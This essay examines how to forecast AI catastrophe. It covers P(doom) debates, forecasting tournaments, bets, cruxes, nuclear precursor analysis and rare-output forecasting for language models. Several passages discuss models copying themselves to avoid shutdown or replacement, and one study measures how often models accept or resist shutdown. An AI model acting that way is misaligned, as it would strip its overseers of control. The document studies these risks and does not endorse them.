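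Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticizes "P(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The title is the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for a theory too far removed from evidence to be proved false. The essay contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could redo Graunt's calculations, and the next year's records could prove his estimate wrong. But neither humanity's survival nor its extinction could prove a P(doom) of 30 per cent wrong, because the forecast allows for both.

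The same is true of a 30 per cent chance of rain, so this can't be the whole objection. The Cosmos essay accepts a skilled forecaster's 17 per cent for a ceasefire because the forecaster has given that probability hundreds of times, and the events happened about 17 per cent of the time. P(doom) lacks comparable cases, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also make.

P(doom) estimates can still be meaningful. A catastrophe would cut the odds of the 0.12 per cent view by a factor of 167, so that view could be refuted. The essay itself calls the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0 per cent a "logical impossibility", since nobody can rule out something whose conditions are untested. If his estimate is mistaken, at least one P(doom) is wrong, and the dispute over the others is about weak evidence rather than whether they mean anything.

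The essay gives better practical advice than its title suggests. It recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, and funding a mix of cheap, reversible precautions, much as governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. Someone still has to decide how to divide the money between AI and pandemics, and the essay acknowledges that narrow findings alone can't settle this.

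Discarding every estimate of a risk would not make the risk smaller. Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this fallacy and imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Hardly anyone would be reassured by the lack of any record of such visits.

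Choosing a reference class doesn't remove the difficulty. One person can argue that none of a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, so the rate is about zero. Another can answer that a more intelligent human species has arisen about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, so the rate is about 100 per cent. The second history is very debatable, and so is the relevance of the first. Alexander's own estimate was 33 per cent, but the post doesn't show how he derived it.

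Alexander also says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50 per cent. This has the same problem he finds in a rival argument, which lists 100 possible futures and gives each 1 per cent. Someone totally uncertain about "AI causes extinction" is presumably equally uncertain about "AI causes extinction by accident" and "AI causes extinction on purpose", and the three can't all be 50 per cent unless the last two always happen together.

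The starship example is a good answer to complacency but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never say that AI will be fine and who want policies that would help across a wide range of risks. It does apply to their claim that restricting AI development is likely to raise the risk of extinction. A reader reasonably asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Being right and being protected

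A forecaster with an excellent record on yes-or-no questions may still be a poor guide to large losses. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff depends on the size of the event. An election bet is a binary, while owning a house in an earthquake zone is a vanilla exposure.

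Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates this with a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. If, to use invented numbers, the market has a 70 per cent chance of rising 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of falling 10 per cent, the trader's bet loses seven times out of ten but makes 2.3 per cent on average. Sellers of peso futures before August 1976 were in the same position.

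The gap is widest for what Taleb calls fat-tailed quantities, where a few huge cases dominate the total. For a common type of fat tail, the average size of events above a high threshold is α / (α − 1) times the threshold, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average is 1.5 times the threshold when α is 3, and 7.7 times when α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an illustration. In the second case, even if a forecaster knows exactly how often disasters pass the threshold, a planner who budgets for a loss of that size will be short by a factor of nearly eight on average. A bet that pays a fixed sum in a "collapse" is also poor insurance, because nobody knows beforehand how large the sum needs to be.

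Yes-or-no questions leave out a great deal about AI disasters short of extinction. The question "Will AI kill at least ten million people?" has the same answer, and the forecaster gets the same score, whether ten million people die or four billion. A yes-or-no question about extinction loses much less information because extinction always means that everyone dies.

Taleb and several co-authors called the study of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) a "masquerade" that pretended to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the research had never tried to measure them. The tournament organisers had picked questions about events that experts thought 10 to 90 per cent likely, so that the outcomes would be known soon and forecasters' answers would differ usefully. Tetlock and his colleagues agreed that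 training may help less as events get rarer, and that it might take centuries to discover who is well calibrated on the rarest events.

Tetlock and colleagues counter that a policy of guarding against disasters regardless of their probability would let anyone with a frightening story veto any technology, and they give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Whoever decides which stories are too far-fetched is making a probability judgement, whether or not they state it. This seems right, and it applies to the Cosmos essay too, but it doesn't ensure that the judgement will be any good.

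### Grading forecasters against one another

A tournament with questions about 2100 could score forecasters against something available sooner. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) split skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

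Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. All three could write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The two less careful answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the serious work, and if everyone who does it expects the others to reach the same answer.

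Researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. Rewarding closeness to the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the panel group did slightly worse than the Brier group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

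The panel in that experiment was suited to its role, since the superforecasters' own median error was −0.87. No panel has shown such skill on AI catastrophe. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless proposes the method for extinction risks, where ordinary scoring is unworkable. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20 per cent but expects the other group's median to be 1 per cent would expect to score best by writing 1 per cent. The rule therefore encourages forecasters to predict the panel's median honestly, but it elicits their honest opinion about AI only if they trust the panel to be right.

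Karger and colleagues foresaw this problem, along with laziness and collusion. They also foresaw that forecasters might ignore private information, assuming that the other group lacks it, and they suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent.

The assumption that hard work leads people to the same answer looks weakest for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that months of discussion in an earlier tournament, with prizes for persuasion, changed few minds. They also expect published medians to become an anchor. If everybody knows that the last panel said 0.4 per cent, then 0.4 is a safe guess for what the next panel will say, whatever the evidence. Rounds would then agree because forecasters copied the earlier median, but the agreement would look like growing knowledge.

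### Bets that pay the pessimist first

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't use a payout after extinction, so Caplan paid him $100 at the start. If AI hasn't ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of Caplan's bet. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if people had permanently lost control to AI but survived. He would also formally win if someone deliberately destroyed the world with an AI under human control. Yudkowsky also had an unusual motive for betting. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky hoped to use that talent to save the world.

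Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and Caplan describes the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. Accepting the wager does not by itself show how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is, because its appeal also depends on the rate at which he can borrow. If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he comes out ahead on average only if the chance of doom is above 50 per cent. But a bank loan would not have to be repaid after the end of the world either, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5 per cent above inflation does better by borrowing from a bank, however likely doom is. One who can only borrow at 15 per cent should take Caplan's money even if he expects to live to 100.

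A second pessimist, Greg Colbourn, accepted a similar deal in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation and due in 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, the real interest rate is at least 19 per cent a year. Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and thinks they would if they meant what they said. This is a fair criticism of someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a person who puts doom at 20 per cent has, by their own estimate, an 80 per cent chance of facing the debt.

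The optimist has to trust that the pessimist will still have the money to repay him. Collateral would solve this but make the bet pointless for the pessimist, who would have less to spend before 2030 after locking away $500 than if he had never taken the $250.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem, though it is less visible. Buyers who care only about money should offer nothing for a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by a certain date, even if they are certain it will be. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if people survive, ties up the buyer's money until that date. If the date is four years away and safe investments earn 5 per cent a year, someone certain of survival would pay only 82 cents for it. The survival contract could therefore trade at 82 cents, implying an 18 per cent chance of extinction, even if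 nobody in the market expected extinction.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, traders priced AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 7 per cent in a question listed among those related to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. A nearly identical question, which the site would cancel in 2027 without declaring a winner, stood at 12 per cent. The traders can't have thought AI both 7 and 12 per cent likely to kill everyone by about the same date. The cancellation rule may not explain the gap, since small markets are often inconsistent, but neither price should be read as a probability.

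Bettors can avoid these distortions by choosing an event that both sides would survive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one such agreement from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll, an economist, and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, the first side should expect to gain if it thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. Either side can collect, and official statistics will probably settle the bet. But the bet concerns growth, and AI could cause explosive growth without harming anyone, or cause a catastrophe in a year when output barely changed.

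## Testing forecasters on earlier and smaller questions

MacAskill and Moll will learn soon after the end of 2033 who won their bet on growth. It is less clear whether the result should change anyone's mind about catastrophe, and the same doubt applies to every forecast that people can check early.

An early result can show who forecasts well, which is useful if their skill carries over to the question that is still unanswered. It can also test rival views directly, but only if the people who hold them predicted different results. Forecasters call an early question a crux if its answer would change what a person believes about the larger question.

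Few earlier questions have answers that would substantially change estimates of catastrophic risk. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argued in March 2022 that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback is slow and reliable proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute started such a tournament that June despite these problems.

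### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran until October 2022 and had 169 participants. Just over half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other threats. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing a year in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

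Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and recording their reasons. The Institute offered money for persuasive arguments and accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median estimates. A catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

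| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, but both are so small that humanity's survival to 2030 would lower the odds that the experts are right by only 0.02 per cent. The groups differed much less about what to do. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both gave AI the largest share.

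Participants were paid to argue for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

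The format may be partly to blame. In the forum discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. Commenters also noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The experts' figure of 3 per cent therefore does not fairly represent expert opinion.

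The general public gave even odder results. The Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. It later asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

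The examples may have pulled the answers down as much as the change of format did, since most people rarely think about such small numbers. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, most of whom had already formed a view. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still move an estimate by a factor of 600. The gap between 0.38 and 3 per cent is small compared with the effect a change of wording can have on untrained people, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on forecasters.

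### Eight weeks of trying to agree

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They held video calls in pairs, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

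At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12 and 20. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited governments' and the public's reaction to AI that spring, so even this small convergence owed little to the debate. (The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A world where billions lived on under AI control would not have counted.)

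The two sides were closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Such outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. But the two sides disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045, and the sceptics expected it in 2450.

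### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour. For every question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the chances of catastrophe under the two answers, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the original forecast.

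In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. The crux is whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which she thinks is 35 per cent likely. She would raise her forecast to 28 per cent if this happened, which implies that she would lower it to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, her expected penalty on the catastrophe question is 0.500 if she knows nothing more and 0.490 if she first learns the answer to the crux. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would cut the penalty to zero, so learning the answer to the crux is worth about 2 per cent as much.

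That was close to the best the concerned group could find. Its top crux, worth 2.4 per cent to the median member, was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' top crux, worth 1.2 per cent, was whether the median superforecaster would raise the chance of extinction to at least 5 per cent. Each side was mostly waiting to see whether people like themselves would change their minds, which leaves open what would persuade those people. Six questions were worth nothing to the median person on either side, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems and whether US growth would average 4 per cent.

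The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The forecasts below are from the pair in the middle of the ranking, identified by the aliases the researchers gave them.

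| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates. Because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael, the gap still shrinks on average, but only by about one percentage point, or 5 per cent.

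Yael doesn't expect her forecast to fall, since a 31.5 per cent chance of rising to 30.5 and a 68.5 per cent chance of falling to 19.4 average out at 22.9. Only someone who thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does can expect her forecast to fall. The researchers put the chance of a yes at 22 per cent, a blend of the pair's two forecasts, and nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from the difference between that figure and Yael's 31.5. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely a yes was, the expected gap between their forecasts would not have narrowed.

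It also matters whether the two sides interpret the answer in the same way. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2 per cent, a far wider difference than Blake and Yael's. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people had AI under control, and others as a sign of how powerful AI had become. MacAskill's bet with Moll concerns a similar growth rate, so people will probably disagree in the same way about what its result means.

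An observer can learn more from the METR question than the 5 per cent suggests. The median concerned participant put the probability of a yes at 25 per cent and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent, so a yes would multiply the odds of the concerned side's view against the sceptics' by 25, and a no would multiply them by 0.76. But the median sceptic would raise their probability of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 per cent after a yes. That may be reasonable, because a sceptic could be wrong about whether AI can copy itself and still be right that killing everyone is very hard. The factor of 25 applies to each side's whole set of beliefs, so it is evidence about catastrophe only to the extent that those beliefs are true or false together.

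### How the short forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

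| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio, experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030. A year after the first gold-level result, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had earned perfect scores.

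The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress by somewhere between about 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1, and I would put the figure nearer the lower end. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, which is far too strong because the rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four results. Treating them as a single observation gives about 2.5 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They overestimated progress in green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicts no change, although the median of all their forecasts did somewhat better. Accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk, so the tournament gives no reason yet to trust either the worried or the unworried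 group more on the grounds of skill. Skill on short-run questions may still carry over to long-run ones, because scores from 38 questions are noisy enough to hide a modest link.

Superforecasters seem to have learned from the surprise. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2026 it asked them when AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in 2022, but they now expect AI to reach this milestone sooner.

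Even 2028 may be too late an estimate. Early in 2026 the best model METR had measured could do five-hour software tasks about half the time, and on the trend since 2019 that length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 and wrote a month later that the software ones already felt much too conservative. By December 2026 leading systems often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a lower bar than 80 per cent of the time.

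### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the opposite error. Its *Timelines Forecast* relied partly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long people take) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecast also required the AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. The scenario predicted specific benchmark scores and events for specific months, so it is unusually easy to grade.

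In early 2026 the scenario's own team judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In late September 2025 an outside reader had checked one benchmark and found scores a few points below the scenario's August figure. The reader expected scores to reach that figure in October or November, taking 40 to 50 per cent longer than forecast. The two assessments agree fairly well, because at 65 per cent of the pace everything takes about 54 per cent longer, so a milestone two years away in the scenario would take just over three years.

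The authors had said that the scenario ran faster than their median forecast, so they expected a lag. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the scenario's dates can't count as evidence of foresight when they come true. The outside reader added that forecasts only a few months ahead are weak evidence of accuracy. Whether a scenario runs late or on time also doesn't show whether it is right about how it ends.

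Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey that comes closer to testing the worldview behind *AI 2027*. About half of the survey's questions cover benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest cover real-world effects, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and people losing control of AI. The questions about real-world effects are harder to score but more directly relevant to catastrophe.

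### What an error about speed implies

If superforecasters were so wrong about the pace of AI, their low estimates of catastrophe may be wrong too, and their own answers give some support for this. After the 2022 tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who now thinks such AI is nearly certain by 2070 should therefore roughly quadruple their estimate.

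There is also reason to doubt the 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption failed badly for AI benchmarks, and it supports the sceptics' belief that humanity won't die out quickly.

The opposite answer is that the speed of AI progress and its danger are separate questions. The 2023 sceptics expected very capable AI by 2100 but put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent. They argued that killing everyone is difficult, that AI has no obvious reason to do it, and that people would respond to early signs of trouble. An AI system winning an Olympiad medal doesn't affect any of these arguments. Fast progress can even support the sceptics' case, because people are now using more capable systems than most forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected by this date, and no catastrophe has followed.

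METR's survey *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (August 2025) separates the question of how capable AI will become from the question of how much that would speed up progress. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, so that two years would bring as much as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. When the survey told both groups to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent, so most of the disagreement disappeared.

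But the experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, was also above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming that progress had become three or even ten times faster did not close the gap. The sample was tiny and the experts were not representative, so the exact figures mean little. The pattern does match the 2023 project, though, where people who agreed about what AI would be able to do still disagreed about what would follow.

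Sceptics who were wrong about how fast AI would advance should at least adopt the higher risk estimate they gave for a world with advanced AI. How much further they should raise it depends on how much they now trust the experts' reasoning about danger. A sceptic who gives a fifth of the weight to the experts' 6 per cent and the rest to the superforecasters' 1 per cent arrives at 2 per cent. That is about nine times the original estimate, but still far below the concerned group's 20 per cent.

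### A good crux and a bad one

An onlooker who thinks the two sides of the 2023 project are equally likely to be right would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 10 per cent, halfway between their estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent. Consider two invented questions with answers due by the end of 2028.

One question is whether two independent groups will each catch a leading model repeatedly trying to copy itself to outside computers to avoid being replaced. To count, the model must not have been told to protect itself or have shown any sign of recognising a test. The other question is whether a model will score above 95 per cent on a named set of day-long programming tasks. The probabilities are invented too.

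| Question | Worried view's chance of yes | Sceptical view's chance of yes | Likelihood ratio after yes | Likelihood ratio after no | Onlooker's chance of catastrophe after yes | After no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 | 18% | 8% |
| Programming score | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 | 10% | 7% |

The programming question is a bad crux because both sides expect the answer to be yes. A no would be informative, but the onlooker puts the chance of that at only 7.5 per cent. METR's respondents dismissed a real benchmark of day-long research tasks for the same reason, since many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

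The self-copying question is better because the two sides expect different answers, and either answer would change the onlooker's view. It would still need careful wording, because people who think AI is safe may assume that any yes will be a technicality, while people who think it is dangerous imagine something alarming. In 2023 some concerned participants said that a yes from METR would reassure them, because it would show that testers could find dangerous abilities in time. Both sides should therefore write down beforehand how likely they think each answer is and what they would conclude from it.

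The 18 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that whichever side is right about self-copying is right about catastrophe. Suppose the onlooker adds a third view, on which models are just as likely to try to copy themselves (40 per cent) but the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent, because people can contain them. If all three views start out equally likely, a yes raises the onlooker's estimate of catastrophe from 7 to 10 per cent, rather than from 10 to 18. To improve on that estimate, the onlooker needs evidence about how often small failures of control grow into large ones.

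## Estimating large failures from small ones

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because accidents that damage a reactor core are too rare for them to estimate the frequency by counting. They instead study precursors, which are smaller failures or near misses that share part of their causal path with a larger disaster, and estimate how likely each one was to have led to that disaster.

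In 1978 a review committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors, and in March 1979 an accident damaged a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC started its precursor programme that summer. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim is to estimate the risk from all American plants together, not from any single plant.

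### From a near miss to a probability

Nuclear plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), contractors compare each report with a checklist of worrying events, such as a loss of outside power, and discard about 85 per cent of the reports. Analysts then review the rest, and can often use a simple worst-case calculation to show that an event was minor.

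For the remaining events, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant. The model contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would damage the core, with a probability for each failure. The analyst treats whatever failed during the event as certain to fail, leaves the other probabilities unchanged, and recalculates the probability of core damage. Other analysts check the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

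If an event could have started an accident, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. If inspectors found broken equipment, the result is the extra probability of core damage while the equipment was out of action. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. In 2024, plants sent in 165 reports, and analysts examined 24 of them. The year's total was ten precursors, including one found by an inspection.

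A storm in Iowa shows how the calculation works. On 10 August 2020, winds of more than 80 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources of the Duane Arnold plant. The reactor shut down safely, but its fuel still gave off heat, and the cooling equipment depended on two diesel generators. Both ran until outside power returned about 25 hours later, and the core was unharmed. The table shows how the NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) treated the main events.

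| Part of the plant | What happened | What the model assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power | Lost for about 25 hours | Certain to fail and stay off for at least 12 hours |
| Strainer in one generator's cooling water | Clogged with storm debris, and operators bypassed it | Certain to clog, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that operators fail to bypass it |
| Two diesel generators | Both ran throughout | Ordinary chance of failing |
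| Restoring outside power within 24 hours | Possible after about 23 hours | 2 in 1,000 chance that operators fail to do it |

The estimated probability of core damage per storm was 8 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. In the most likely sequence, which accounted for 35 per cent of that probability, both generators and both systems that pump water into the reactor at high pressure fail, and operators cannot restore power within half an hour. It would take about 1,250 such storms, on average, to produce one damaged core, so nobody could learn this probability by waiting.

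The figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives a preliminary estimate of 1 in 1,000, which did not account for the chance of restoring outside power within 24 hours. Leaving out the plant's portable emergency pumps and generators would raise the final figure about tenfold. If operators were five times as likely to make mistakes with that equipment, it would more than double.

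A few bad events also account for most of the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. The probability of core damage exceeded 1 in a million for only 262 of them, 1 in 1,000 for 26, and 1 in 10 for three. If every event had the lowest probability in its band, the probabilities would add up to about 0.36 expected core-damage accidents, and those three events would contribute 0.30 of that.

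### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

AI developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and people then send it billions. The rule of three uses only the fact that no test answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by measuring how close each query came to producing a harmful answer.

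Language models generate text partly at random, so a request for instructions to make a poison might get a refusal 999 times and a useful answer once. That query's "elicitation probability" would be 1 in 1,000. Much of the danger after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

Write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Using the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues expect that for large *n*:

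−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵏ

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that *Q* is 1 in 10,000 for the top query in 100, and 1 in 1,000 for the top query in 1,000. Then −ln *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and under the formula it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, so *Q* is 0.6 per cent at 10,000 queries and 2 per cent at 100,000. The developer should therefore expect someone to find a query that works about one time in 50, although no query in the test came near that rate.

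To test the method, the researchers generated large sets of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. About 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error and this percentage cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and average errors in absolute terms were below two percentage points.

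The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. This improvement is useful because a forecast that is too low would give a developer false confidence.

Jones and colleagues also tested choices closer to loss of control, such as whether a model would accept a change that temporarily shut it down. They asked multiple-choice questions with varied background instructions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 on questions where the model had never favoured the misaligned answer in the small test. Developers most need forecasts in these cases. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do if it faced the choice.

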